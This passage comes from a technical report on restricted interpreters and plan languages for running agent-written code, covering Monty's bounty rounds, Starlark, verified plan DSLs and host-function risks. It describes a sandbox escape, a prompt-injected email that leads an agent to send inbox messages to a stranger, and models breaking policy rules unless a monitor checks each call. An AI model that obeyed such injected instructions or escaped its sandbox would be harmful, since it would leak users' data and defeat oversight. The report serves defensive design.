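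Version 0.0.16 fixed the escape by adding every object the unsafe code relied on to the set of roots. Pydantic also reviewed all the unsafe blocks again and declared "more confidence than ever" in Monty's security. That seems generous so soon after the escape, since the engineers had already documented the unsafe code's assumptions and tested it with Miri, a tool that detects memory errors in Rust, and still missed the problem. They also acknowledged that the collector's design did not prevent a future programmer from forgetting another root.

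### Rounds 2 and 3

Pydantic opened a second round on 30 May and doubled the prize to $10,000. Hugging Face and Prefect, a company that makes tools for MCP servers, both use Monty and helped pay for the round. Hugging Face tells developers not to rely on its own LocalPythonExecutor as a security boundary, but it runs model-written code for its MCP server in Monty. Prefect said it contributed because Monty ran inside the application, so "a sandbox escape is a host compromise".

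Nobody escaped in round 2 or read either of the two secrets on the server. Participants did find crashes, unusual cases in the resource limits and differences from CPython, according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, published on 12 August.

Round 3 ran for the rest of August, with a prize of up to $20,000. This time participants connected to a remote server that gave each of them a separate Monty process. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty*, each session was limited to 10 MiB of memory and five seconds of running time, and there was no second sandbox behind Monty. Pydantic also offered to pay anyone who got out of a mounted directory or crashed the server itself.

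Pydantic doesn't appear to have published the result. In November its product page said only that the round "ran through August 2026". Plushcap's *Pydantic Blog*, a list of the company's posts up to 25 November, includes no announcement of the result. Pydantic had planned to release version 1 after the round, and by 24 November Monty had reached version 1.7.0, which Pydantic labels stable. That is consistent with either no escape or an escape that Pydantic fixed before the release.

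### Separate processes and emptied environments

The biggest change between May and August was to run Monty in a pool of worker processes, separate from the application. Pydantic (2026) acknowledges that a Monty process "can never be made fully crash-proof against memory errors". Now, if a worker crashes, the application receives an error and the pool starts a replacement.

Each worker also starts with no environment variables, except one on Windows. Applications often store passwords and access tokens in these variables, and Kwan's attack in round 1 read one that held such a secret. The application treats every message from a worker as untrusted and checks it, in case an attacker has taken over the worker.

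These changes protect the application well against crashes but only partly against an escape. On a developer's own machine, Monty still runs without a container or virtual machine. A worker normally runs under the same account as the application, so an attacker who controlled the worker could probably read the account's files and connect to the network. PraisonAI's separate process had the same weakness. Pydantic's statement that "your process is never at risk" refers to crashed workers, not escapes.

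One worker may also serve many users in turn. By default, the pool replaces a worker after 1,000 sessions, and until then an attacker who controlled it could see later users' data. Pydantic advises using each worker only once if the users don't trust each other.

An application can avoid much of this risk by running the workers on another machine. An attacker who escapes then controls that machine instead of the one with the application and its secrets. Pydantic's commercial server also adds operating-system isolation. This is a sensible precaution, though it seems inconsistent with the title of the February article, "you probably don't need a full sandbox".

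Some set-ups have less protection. Rust programmers can still run Monty inside their own process, where a crash in Monty also crashes the application. A remote server that accepts Monty's messages may run ordinary CPython, in which case its safety depends entirely on the container or virtual machine around it.

### How much a bounty can prove

Kwan's escape broke the memory safety of the underlying interpreter, as the CPython bug behind CVE-2025-22153 could. Most escapes from the older Python sandboxes instead followed Python's references from a permitted object to a forbidden one. Pydantic has closed off that family of attacks, and a reviewer of Monty no longer needs to know what `numpy` imports.

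The remaining code is also easier to review than the CPython source that pysandbox depended on, because the most dangerous errors in Monty should involve a small number of unsafe blocks. But reviewers have to check everything those blocks depend on as well. Reviewing the blocks alone would not have been enough to prevent the round 1 escape, because the collector, which is outside them, broke the assumptions they relied on.

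The bounties are weaker evidence of Monty's security than their numbers suggest. The number of requests is a poor measure of effort, since a script can send thousands of useless ones. Before April, nobody was known to have escaped from Monty, although its collector had several faults. A skilled researcher with a reason to look then escaped in less than two days. Pydantic itself said that 1.5 million requests didn't cover every possible attack.

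Round 2 is better evidence, because about ten weeks passed without an escape. Flaws as easy to find as the first one were probably gone. The round is much weaker evidence about flaws that would take an expert months to find, especially for a prize of $10,000. In August, the cloud company Vercel set aside $1 million for attacks on its own virtual-machine sandbox and offered up to $50,000 per report, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. An attacker with a working escape might also earn more by using it than by reporting it.

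The tests are already partly out of date. Monty supports more of Python than it did in the spring, and its remote connection uses a different protocol than in round 3. These changes add code that the participants never attacked. Pydantic now pays for vulnerability reports year-round, which should help.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI models now do original security research. With these models, an attacker can put far more expert effort into finding a flaw than a few hundred volunteers did in the spring. The agent inside the sandbox may be able to do the same.

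A developer who can't accept that risk can put the whole pool of workers in a container and keep the application outside it. The container only has to start once, so each new session should still start in a few milliseconds.

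## Starlark: a Python dialect without unbounded loops, recursion or input and output

Monty runs much of ordinary Python but blocks access to the machine. Starlark also restricts the language itself. It looks like Python, but in its standard form it has no `while` loops, recursion, classes or exceptions, and a program can't open a file or read the clock. Google engineers designed it for Bazel, a tool that builds large software projects, and originally called it Skylark. Bazel users list the programs to build in Starlark files and write Starlark functions to add support for new programming languages.

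A contributor explains in a GitHub discussion that Bazel's designers mostly wanted to rule out code that would get in the way of repeatable and parallel builds, and that security was not the main aim. The Starlark project advertises that "It is safe to execute untrusted code", but a comment from the project behind the Go interpreter, quoted in the same discussion, reads "we've never claimed that it is secure for running untrusted code".

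The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a Starlark program has very few ways to reach the host's files or network but can easily crash the host or use up its memory.

### Loops that have to end

A `for` loop in Starlark goes through a finite sequence, such as a list or a range of numbers. If the loop tries to add items to the list it is going through, Starlark stops the program with an error. Python allows this, so a Python loop may never end. Starlark functions also can't call themselves, directly or through another function. These rules mean that Starlark programs end. According to the language definition in Google's *Starlark in Go*, they also keep Starlark from being Turing complete, so some computations can't be written in it.

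Suppose the calendar assistant has asked a service to export a year of appointments and needs to wait for the result. In Python, the model might write this:

```python
import time

state = export_state("job-7")
while state == "running":
    time.sleep(5)
    state = export_state("job-7")
print(state)
```

If the export hangs, this program never stops. Standard Starlark rejects it before it starts, because `import` is a reserved word and `while` is not available. The model has to choose a limit instead:

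```python
def wait_for(job):
    for attempt in range(60):
        state = export_state(job)
        if state != "running":
            return state
        pause(5)
    return "still running"

print(wait_for("job-7"))
```

The loop is inside a function because standard Starlark doesn't allow `for` or `if` statements anywhere else. The developer has to supply `pause` as a host function, since the language has no clock. After 60 checks and five minutes of pauses, the model receives "still running" and can decide what to do next.

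The rule makes the model set a limit on the number of iterations, but that limit can be too large to be useful. With a range of a trillion, the same program could keep polling for about 158,000 years. An application can also remove the guarantee that loops end by giving the program a sequence of unknown length to loop over, such as a stream of incoming messages.

### No files, clock or random numbers

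The core language has no functions for files, networks, the time or random numbers, and dictionaries always return their keys in the order the program added them, so a program does the same thing every time it runs. Bazel needs this because a build that depended on the time of day would be very hard to debug.

This repeatability helps an agent's developer investigate mistakes. If the host records what each host function returned, the developer can replay a program exactly and find out why it proposed the wrong afternoon. Without that record, the result depends on `get_weather`, which may return something different tomorrow. An application can also let programs read the clock. The change log of Google's Go interpreter mentions a `time` module with a `now` function, and a host that adds this module loses some of the repeatability.

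A program imports other code with a `load` statement that names a module and the values to take from it. The application controls what each module name refers to and can refuse them all. Starlark has no standard library on disk to import from, so a program has no equivalent of reaching `os` through `random` in Python.

### Values that a program can't change

When a Starlark module finishes running, the interpreter freezes its global values and everything reachable from them. Any later attempt to change them fails. Bazel can run many files in parallel and let them share these values without locks, because no file can alter a value while another is reading it.

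Freezing also protects an application's data. A Starlark host can freeze the list of appointments so that the program can read it but not delete anything from it. An application using RestrictedPython should pass a copy instead.

Freezing is a drawback when an agent needs to update its variables over several turns. If the host runs each program as a separate module, the variables can persist, but they are frozen. A second program could read the list of dry afternoons that the first one made, but adding Saturday to it would cause an error. The second program would have to copy the list and change the copy.

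### Fewer features to check

Starlark has no classes, exceptions or reflection (features that let a program examine itself). Most of the escapes from restricted Python used such features. A Starlark string has methods such as `split` but no fields and, unlike a Python string, no link to a class.

Starlark's format strings are also much more limited than Python's. The braces in `"{title}"` can hold only an argument's number or name, not the attribute lookups that caused the format-string flaws in RestrictedPython and PraisonAI.

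A developer may add application-specific types with their own fields and methods, and is responsible for what they expose. Checking these types is a much smaller job than checking all of CPython's objects, because the developer starts from nothing and chooses each field and method to add.

Starlark has no exceptions, so if `get_weather` fails for Wednesday, the agent's program stops and loses the forecasts it already had for Monday and Tuesday. A developer can reduce this problem by writing host functions that return an error as an ordinary value, which the program can test for.

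Models also have to avoid Python features that Starlark doesn't support. The line that collected three days of rainfall for LocalPythonExecutor runs unchanged in Starlark, but Starlark rejects `import statistics`, chained comparisons such as `0 <= i < n`, loops over the characters of a string, and formats such as `{:.1f}`, which rounds a number to one decimal place. These mistakes produce errors that the model can fix, but a few other differences change the result without producing an error. For example, `len("café")` is 4 in Python, which counts characters, but 5 in the Go interpreter, which counts bytes.

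### Three interpreters with different rules

Starlark has at least three interpreters, written in Java, Go and Rust. Facebook took over the Rust one from Google, as Facebook's *rust starlark library* (2021) describes, and uses it in its build tool Buck2. The interpreters differ on the rules that guarantee termination:

| | Java | Go | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of use | Bazel | Shac | Buck2 |
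| Recursion | not allowed | only if the host enables it | allowed |
| `for` loop outside a function | not allowed | only if the host enables it | allowed |

The Java column is based on Bazel's *Starlark Language*, an older page. Bazel restricts the language further in its BUILD files, where users can't define functions and must use list comprehensions for any repetition. An agent's developer could similarly give different programs different subsets of the language.

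Facebook's *Starlark in Rust* (2020) lists recursion among its extensions to the standard. A recursive function may never return, so a program run under this interpreter is not guaranteed to end.

The Go interpreter lets the application choose whether to allow `while` loops. According to the documentation *Shac runtime standard library*, Shac, a code-checking tool from Google's Fuchsia operating-system project, allows them, which makes a program's work potentially unbounded. A developer who chooses Starlark so that programs will finish should therefore check the interpreter and its settings.

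Even under the strict settings, a program without recursion can send the interpreter into an endless loop, according to the project page of Google's *Starlark in Go*. A list can contain itself, and the loop can occur when a built-in operation tries to visit everything inside such a list.

### Programs that end too late

A program that is certain to end may still need more memory or time than any computer has. This function doubles a string 40 times:

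```python
def grow():
    s = "x"
    for i in range(40):
        s = s + s
    return s
```

The function follows every rule of the language, but the string doubles with each pass, from 2 characters after the first to 2^40 after the last. At one byte per character, that is about 1.1 terabytes. A laptop with 16 GB of memory would run out at about the 34th doubling, probably within seconds.

Running time can grow in the same way. If a program nests *k* loops and each goes through *n* items, the innermost line runs *n*^*k* times. With 100 items, two loops give 10,000 steps and four give 100 million. At ten million steps a second, a generous assumption for a small interpreter, six loops would take about 28 hours. Eight loops, which fit in a ten-line program, would take about 32 years.

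The host therefore needs limits on time and memory whether or not the language has `while`. With those limits, the host stops an endless loop at the same point as a 32-year one, so banning `while` adds almost no protection against an attacker.

Starlark's ban on unbounded loops is more useful against mistakes than against deliberate misuse. A model can accidentally write an endless loop by failing to update the loop's condition, but it is unlikely to nest eight loops by accident. Starlark also rejects a `while` loop before the program starts, whereas a time limit might stop the program after it has sent half of its invitations.

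### Counting steps and memory

The Go interpreter lets the host limit how many steps a program may take. The count is the same on every run and every machine, so a program that exceeds its limit always stops at the same place. This fits Starlark's aim of repeatability and makes failures easy to reproduce.

But the number of steps is a poor measure of the resources a program uses, as it is in LocalPythonExecutor. The doubling function loops only 40 times, so a step limit of any practical size would not stop it. The host can also cancel a program, for instance when a timer runs out, but a slow built-in function stops early only if its author wrote it to check for cancellation.

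The Go interpreter can't limit a program's memory. It rejects some very large single requests, including repeating a string past about a billion bytes, but a program can use just as much memory through many smaller requests. Google explains that a program's memory use is hard even to define, because programs can share frozen values and it isn't clear which program's total they should count toward. Measuring it would also require a garbage collector that could follow references through both Starlark's data and the application's.

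Google advises running Starlark in a separate process, using the operating system to limit its memory, and killing it if it takes too long. The interpreter starts very quickly, so this usually adds little overhead. Google added the advice in about September 2026, and it is much more useful to an agent's developer than the promise that untrusted code is safe.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, maintains a fork of the Go interpreter that tries to count memory. Built-in functions report how much they are about to allocate, and the host sets a limit for the program. This can stop the doubling function early, but only if every function reports accurately, including the ones the application's developer writes. Monty uses a simpler method, in which each worker counts every byte requested from its memory allocator, according to Pydantic's *resource limits*.

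Buck2 limits each build file to 2 GB of memory. According to Buck2's *Debugging Excess Starlark Peak Memory*, the limit exists because the Rust interpreter frees unused memory only between a file's top-level statements, not while a function is running. Memory can therefore build up on a server that evaluates many files at once. Even with the limit, 64 files evaluated at once could in principle use 128 GB, so a host that runs many agents' programs in parallel also needs a total limit.

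### Crashes in the interpreters

The published flaws in the Go interpreter mostly concern crashes and exhausted resources. One let a program with deeply nested brackets crash the whole application. Starlark bans recursion in programs, but the interpreter's scanner and parser, which read a program before it runs, call themselves once for each level of brackets. Enough levels could overflow the stack, the memory that tracks unfinished function calls.

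Google fixed this in mid-2026 under the advisory number GHSA-wcqm-92f8-mh2v. According to *syntax*, Google's description of the fix, the scanner and parser now count the levels and reject a program that has too many. Google also added a test for recursive paths through the parser that skip the count. This is better than fixing only the reported case because the test also catches future code that omits the count.

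Another crash came from reserving memory based on a sequence's stated length. A range of numbers takes up almost no memory, however long it is, because the interpreter works out each number when the program needs it. Turning the range into a list requires space for all the numbers at once. In April 2026, the contributor YuvalFradkin1 (2026) reported in *starlark* that three built-in functions reserved this space without checking the size. When they requested an impossible amount of memory, Go's runtime stopped the application.

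YuvalFradkin1 proposed applying the cap that already covered repeated strings. Alan Donovan, who maintains the interpreter, agreed that this would prevent accidents but called it "at best a band-aid", because a determined attacker could easily find other ways to use too much memory. He named three more functions that needed the same check. By the end of November, Google's change log did not list the fix.

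Facebook warns that data structures that refer back to themselves can overflow the stack in the Rust version of the interpreter, and in late 2024 Google fixed a crash in the Go version that occurred when it froze such a structure. The comment quoted on GitHub also mentions hash flooding, in which an attacker chooses dictionary keys that the interpreter stores in the same place, so every lookup becomes slow.

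None of these flaws gives a program access to a file or a network connection, so they are much less serious than the escapes from restricted Python. They still matter to a service that runs many users' agents in one process, since one bad program can end everyone's sessions. Google's separate process deals with most of them, because the application survives when the interpreter crashes.

A flaw that corrupts memory would be worse. A participant in the GitHub discussion points out that an interpreter written in a language without memory safety would practically need to be free of crash bugs to be safe for untrusted code. Go, Java and Rust prevent most memory corruption, but Monty's escape shows that it can still occur in an interpreter written in Rust.

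### Programs written by models and rules written by people

An application needs an interpreter it can embed to run Starlark written by a model. Socket's *Starlark-PyO3* describes a package that provides the Rust interpreter to Python applications as a "sandboxed/restricted Python-like environment". The calendar assistant's developer could register `get_events` and `get_weather` with the interpreter and have the model write short Starlark functions that call them.

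The Rust interpreter allows recursion and may overflow its stack on circular data, so an agent's developer should run it in a separate process with a time limit, even though the package's description repeats the Starlark project's claim about untrusted code.

Starlark is harder for a model to use than Monty. The model has probably seen far less Starlark than Python, Starlark programs can't catch errors, and even `math` is available only if the host supplies it. Starlark's advantages are exact repeatability, frozen data, and interpreters for Go and Java applications. These would matter most for something like an agent that prepares financial reports, where an auditor may want to rerun a program months later and get the same figures.

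OpenAI's Codex instead uses Starlark for the rules that determine which commands may run, while the model itself writes ordinary shell commands. OpenAI's example rule covers `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. The rule lists the words a command must begin with to match, and requires Codex to ask the user before running a matching command. It also includes sample commands that should and shouldn't match, which serve as tests of the rule.

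One of those samples shows the weakness that Anthropic warns of in its own command patterns, because the rule no longer matches if the options come before the word `view`. OpenAI's *running codex safely* says the company uses the rules to let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval, and to block or review specific dangerous ones. If an allow rule fails to match, the user probably just has to answer an extra question or the command stays inside the sandbox, but a blocking rule that fails to match may let a dangerous command through.

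Vaughan (2026) writes in *Execution Policy Rules in Codex CLI* that Codex uses Starlark because it can evaluate rule files safely without a sandbox. The choice is reasonable because rule files can come from a project's folder as well as from the user or the company, and opening a stranger's project shouldn't run their program with full permissions. When several rules match a command, Codex applies the strictest, so a project's file can't loosen the company's rules.

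People write most of these rules, although Vaughan notes that Codex's interface also updates the user's default file. Starlark's limits apply to the rule file, not to the agent. Allowed commands run in an ordinary shell, with whatever access the sandbox and the user's account give them.

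## Languages made for one task, and how well models write them

Starlark leaves out loops that never end, but it is still a general programming language that can handle almost any calculation. A DSL for an agent can be much smaller, with a grammar that contains only the operations of one task. The host can then check a whole program before running any of it, and can prove properties that no checker could prove for Python programs in general. The main drawback is that models have been trained on little or no code in a new language, and in several recent tests they wrote poor code in unfamiliar languages.

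### A plan language with four verbs

Suppose the calendar assistant's only job is to deal with outdoor appointments when rain is forecast. The host gives it a list called `week`, in which each appointment has a title, a day, a place and a rainfall forecast in millimeters. The model may write only this:

```
plan  = one or more steps
step  = NAME = filter NAME where FIELD TEST VALUE
      | NAME = map NAME to FIELD
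      | postpone NAME
      | notify NAME
FIELD = title | day | place | rain
TEST  = is | above | below
```

`filter` keeps the items that pass a test, and `map` takes one field from every item. The other two verbs are host functions. `postpone` moves each appointment in a list to the following week, and `notify` sends the user a list of titles. This program moves the wet appointments and tells the user which ones they were:

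```
outdoor = filter week where place is "outdoors"
wet = filter outdoor where rain above 5
titles = map wet to title
postpone wet
notify titles
```

A checker reads the program from top to bottom and records what each name holds. It rejects a program that uses an undefined name or a field that doesn't exist, or that passes `postpone` a list of titles instead of appointments.

Every program that passes must end soon, and no program in this language can build Starlark's memory-filling string. Neither `filter` nor `map` can make a list longer, so if `week` holds *n* appointments, every later list holds at most *n* items. Each step goes through one list once, so a program with *s* steps handles at most *s* × *n* items. This program has five steps, so for a week of 20 appointments the limit is 100 items.

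The host can also determine what a program might change. A program without the word `postpone` can't alter the calendar, so the host could run it without asking the user. Programs have no branches, so their steps always run in the order written, and the host can confirm that a notification follows every postponement by checking the text.

None of this shows that a program is a good idea. For example, `postpone week` is valid, but it moves every appointment. The proofs also assume that `postpone` works as described.

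The language can't express much, either. The model can't postpone appointments only if more than three are wet, because the language has no way to count or branch. It can't find the driest afternoon, because a test can compare a field only with a fixed value. A designer can add such features, but they complicate the proofs. With an `if`, the checker has to check both branches. An operation that pairs every item in a list with every other produces about *n*² items, and applying it again to the result produces about *n*⁴, so a short program could again run out of memory.

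### Plan languages in two research systems

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a larger language of this kind, with six types of step. A step can load a stored result, call a tool, have an isolated model extract data from text, show something to the user, branch, or loop over a collection. Each condition is a single test from a list of eight. The language leaves out arithmetic, text templates and user-defined functions so that a checker can see which values each step depends on, which the system needs to track data through the program.

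The model writes the whole plan before any tool runs and gets no second attempt. With GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and data tracking off, about 81% of trials got as far as running the plan. The agent completed 53% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking jobs. Girrens and Wang didn't run the same tasks with Python plans, so it isn't clear how many of the failures came from the language.

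*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) attempts stronger proofs. Plans are written in a language that looks like Python and consist of named states, with at most one action between one state and the next. The developer writes formal rules, such as a rule that the agent must check for flights already flown before it cancels a reservation. A verifier called Dafny checks that every tool call gets valid arguments, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the rules. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, confirms that the customer booked it within the past 24 hours, and cancels it. The verifier rejects this plan because it never checks for flown flights, and the model can use the error to repair it.

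GPT-5.4-mini often needed such repairs. On airline customer-service tasks, 23% of its plans passed on the first attempt, and 38 of 60 passed within the limit of eight retries. He and colleagues then supplied verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds, which a plan could call in one step. With these, nearly half the plans passed on the first attempt, and 65 of 68 passed eventually. A designer can therefore make a language easier to write by giving it commands for whole procedures rather than individual steps.

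A proof about a plan protects the user only if the host follows the plan. In Soteria's default mode, the verified plan only guides the model, which still chooses each tool call. GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks with verified plans alone, compared with 26% with unverified plans. The violations stopped only when He and colleagues added a monitor that checked every call as the model made it. Girrens and Wang avoid this problem by having an ordinary interpreter run their plans exactly as written.

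### How models do in languages they have rarely seen

Most DSLs have little public code for models to learn from. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) counts 59 DSLs across Amazon's cloud services, none of which has nearly as much training data as Python.

In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) compared how well models write nine languages by translating the same 227 hard problems into each. Two of the languages, Gleam and MoonBit, are recent and have about 2,900 and 400 public repositories on GitHub, compared with 21.5 million for Python. Four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, solved 59–89% of the problems in Python and Java, 27–84% in less common languages such as Lua and R, and 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit. Further training on the little code available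 raised the success rate in Gleam and MoonBit to about 15%, and a method that also preserved the models' ability to follow instructions raised it above 25%.

These results probably overstate the problem for an agent's DSL. The models are old, they had no documentation in the first test, and both new languages are general-purpose, with far more to learn than a four-verb DSL.

In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models write programs in 18 existing DSLs, for jobs ranging from drawing charts to designing circuits. The models saw no examples. On average, 31% of the programs passed a syntax check and only 12% did the task correctly. The choice of language accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness and the choice of model for 8%. The best closed models would probably score much higher, and including them might make the choice of model matter more.

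One of the 18 languages, an XML format for behavior trees (plans for robots), closely resembles an agent's plan language. The models often produced trees that the robot software accepted, but under 1% were correct. Most of the incorrect trees had the wrong structure or left out a step. The test compares each tree's structure with a reference, so it may have failed some trees that would have worked. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap for PDDL, an older language for describing planning problems. Most of the descriptions were valid, but only 25–34% were correct.

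Familiar syntax helped little in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Models did fairly well in Verilog, which describes digital circuits, and much worse in Verilog-A, which looks similar but describes analog ones. Scores tended to be lower in languages that required more specialist knowledge, though 18 languages are too few to be sure. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026) tested one such language, used to simulate molecules, and 46% of the scripts by newer models passed its automated checks. A calendar language requires no such expertise, so it should be easier for models to write.

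Letting a model run its code and fix its mistakes can greatly improve its results in an unfamiliar language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) reported that leading models solved up to 100% of 80 simple problems in Python but only 0–11% in esoteric languages, which programmers mostly invent as jokes or puzzles. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested newer models with a shell and an interpreter for each language. With these tools, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four languages, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87%.

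However, the agents partly avoided writing in the unfamiliar languages. For Brainfuck, whose only commands are eight punctuation marks, they wrote Python programs that generated the code. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, Opus 4.6 solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

An agent restricted to a DSL can't write a Python program to generate its DSL code. But such a generator only needs to produce text, so a developer could probably run it in a restricted interpreter such as Monty and then check the resulting DSL program as usual. Agents should also need generators much less for a language with readable verbs than for Brainfuck.

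### A guide in the prompt, and error messages

The simplest remedy is to explain the language in the prompt. Al Mazrouei (2025) designed Anka, a language for transforming tables, and taught it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a guide of about 100 lines. Each operation has one form, and its result must have a name, as in `FILTER orders WHERE amount > 1000 INTO large_orders`. Of the Anka programs Haiku wrote, 99.9% were syntactically valid. Haiku solved 95.8% of the tasks in Anka and 91.2% in Python.

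All of Anka's lead comes from ten tasks with three to five operations each, on which it scored 100% and Python 60%. In the other categories that Al Mazrouei reports, Python scored about 95.7% and Anka 95.2%. The reported totals also match an average that leaves out 20 tasks written to trigger common errors. Python's failures often came from reusing a variable name and losing an earlier result, a mistake that current models probably make less often. The experiment is still good evidence that even a weak model can learn the syntax of a small, regular language from a prompt.

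Anka is a small language, but it can still read and write files, send web requests and run `while` loops. A developer would have to remove those features before giving it to an untrusted agent.

Zhou and colleagues found that better prompts raised correctness in established DSLs by an average of only 2.4 percentage points, and lowered it in six of the 18 languages. On five difficult languages, supplying relevant documentation and letting the model repair its program after an error raised correctness by about 16 points. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) likewise found that an agent learned Cangjie, a recent programming language, better by consulting documentation and testing its code than through fine-tuning or retrieval alone.

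### Constraining the output to the grammar

Software can also prevent syntax errors while the model is writing. A model produces text one token at a time, giving every possible next token a score. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser removes the tokens that can't lead to a valid program, and the model chooses from the rest (*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, 2025). After `filter week where`, the calendar assistant could write only `title`, `day`, `place` or `rain`.

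Context-free grammars, the usual kind, can't enforce rules that depend on earlier parts of the program, as *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) discusses. Such a grammar would accept `postpone wte` even if the program had only defined `wet`. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes a fix that offers the model only names that exist at that point. In tests on SQL and two other languages, this eliminated references to things that didn't exist.

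However, constraints can make a model's programs worse. *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which several small models passed fewer tests with constraints than without. The parser checks only whether a token is allowed, so it can push the model into a program it would otherwise have been unlikely to write.

Constraining an agent to write only valid programs could be dangerous. Suppose the user asks the assistant to postpone wet appointments only if there are more than three. An unconstrained model might invent a `count` verb, and the checker would reject the program. Under constraints, the model has to write something valid, perhaps `postpone wet`, which ignores the user's condition. A constrained language should therefore include a step the model can use to report that the language can't express the request.

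### Translating from a Python subset

Models can avoid writing the new language directly. *Quasar* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for code actions whose raw form is a nest of brackets and numbered variables. Models struggled to write it, so Mell and colleagues had them write a subset of Python with function calls, assignments, `if` and `for`, then translated that automatically.

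They compared this with unrestricted Python on 1,000 questions about images, from a dataset called GQA, and on 93 AgentDojo tasks:

| What the model wrote | GQA: ran | GQA: correct | AgentDojo: ran | AgentDojo: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted Python | 99.6% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 64.5% |
| Python subset | 97.9% | 71.4% | 82.8% | 63.4% |
| Python subset, with translation errors sent back | 99.5% | 72.3% | 89.2% | 67.7% |

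Using the subset barely reduced accuracy on these tasks. In the first two rows, the AgentDojo accuracies differ by a single task. The last row doesn't show that the subset is better than Python, because the model got extra attempts that it didn't get with unrestricted Python. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, had trouble staying within the subset. Fine-tuning it on 900 programs written by GPT-5 raised its accuracy on GQA from 65% to 71%.

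Quasar separates a program's internal work, such as loops and comparisons, from its external calls to tools. Its interpreter runs a program by rewriting it. For example, it replaces a loop over three days with three copies of the loop's body. It can start an external call as soon as the call's arguments are available, so three calls to `get_weather` can run at once even though the model wrote an ordinary loop.

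The interpreter can also group calls that need the user's approval into a single request. This cut interruptions by an average of 26% on both benchmarks, and by 97% on 80 research tasks that involved many more calls. However, a user asked to approve dozens of calls at once may do so without reading them all.

### Choosing from a menu

An even narrower design doesn't let the model write a program. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to recursive language models, which store a long document as a variable in a Python session, write code to divide it up and call themselves on the pieces. The paper replaces the model's code with typed combinators, which are ready-made operations such as split, map, filter and reduce, each with fixed input and output types. The model looks at the start of the document and picks one of six task types, and ordinary software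 assembles the program.

This makes the number of model calls predictable. If the software keeps splitting any text longer than *τ* tokens into *k* equal pieces, a document of *n* tokens needs *d* = ⌈log*ₖ*(*n*/*τ*)⌉ rounds of splitting. If ordinary code combines the answers, the system makes at most *k*^*d* + 1 model calls, including one to choose the task type. With *k* = 2 and *τ* = 10,000, a document of 100,000 tokens needs four rounds and at most 17 calls.

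Roy and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on four kinds of task. The combinators beat free-form code in 29 of 36 comparisons, including all 12 with the weakest models but only six of 12 with the strongest. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 13.8% to 35.7%. Free-form code did best on questions about software projects, where strong models invented their own search strategies, such as rereading files. Today's models write much better code than the nine tested, so the gain in accuracy may have largely disappeared. The limit on the number of calls still holds.

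### A familiar subset or a new language

For most agents, a subset of Python seems a better choice than a new language. Quasar's results suggest that strong models perform almost as well when restricted to such a subset, whereas their performance in new languages varies widely and depends on good documentation and on repairing faulty code.

A subset can also be as narrow as a new language, because the guarantees come from what a program can express, whatever its syntax looks like. The rain program could look like this:

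```python
outdoor = [e for e in week if e.place == "outdoors"]
wet = [e for e in outdoor if e.rain > 5]
titles = [e.title for e in wet]
postpone(wet)
notify(titles)
```

If the checker accepts only these few forms and the host translates each line into the matching step of the plan language, the earlier proofs still apply and CPython never runs the program. The model will sometimes write something outside the subset, such as `if len(wet) > 3:`, probably more often than in Mell and colleagues' tests, because their subset allowed branches and general loops. But the checker would catch this before anything in the calendar changed.

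A new language makes more sense when its programs work very differently from Python programs. Python syntax could then mislead the model, much as Verilog syntax seems to mislead models writing Verilog-A. Readability can also justify a new language, since a user who doesn't program can approve `postpone wet` more easily than a list comprehension. If the model provider can enforce a JSON format, a developer may prefer to define the plan in JSON, as Girrens and Wang did, so that the provider prevents most syntax errors.

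## Host functions: how authority returns through the tools

Programs in a sealed interpreter or a four-verb plan language can still affect the outside world through host functions, which run with the application's permissions. A developer who adds a `run_command` function to Monty restores the agent's shell access, however well Pydantic built the interpreter. Few host functions are that powerful, but Microsoft's rule of thumb for all of them is that anything an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or for an attacker who plants instructions.

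Narrower functions, argument checks and human approval reduce this danger. None of them tracks where data came from, so several newer designs do that inside the interpreter or the programming language.

### Two functions that leak an inbox

Suppose an email assistant runs its programs in a flawless interpreter with no file or network access, and the developer supplies two host functions, `read_inbox` and `send_email`. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent emails about Project X to be sent to a manager. In one email in the inbox, a stranger tells the agent to send the top email in the mailbox to the stranger's address.

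If the model follows the instruction, it writes a short program that reads the inbox and passes one message to `send_email`. The interpreter correctly allows both calls, so the stranger receives the email even though nothing has escaped from the sandbox.

The function that reads the inbox and the function that sends email would each be much safer without the other. A program that could only read the inbox would have no way to send the messages out, and one that could only send email would have little private information to include. A developer who reviews host functions one at a time can easily miss the risk of combining them.

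General-purpose functions are worse. A `fetch(url)` function seems only to download pages, but a program can put the text of an email into the address it requests, so the function also sends data out. It may reach internal company services too, because the request comes from the application's own machine. The table gives some narrower replacements:

| Broad function | What it gives back to the program | Narrower replacement |
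|---|---|---|
| `run_command(text)` | the shell | one function for each command the task needs |
| `fetch(url)` | the network, in both directions | `get_forecast(city)` |
| `read_file(path)` | every file the application can read | `read_note(name)` |
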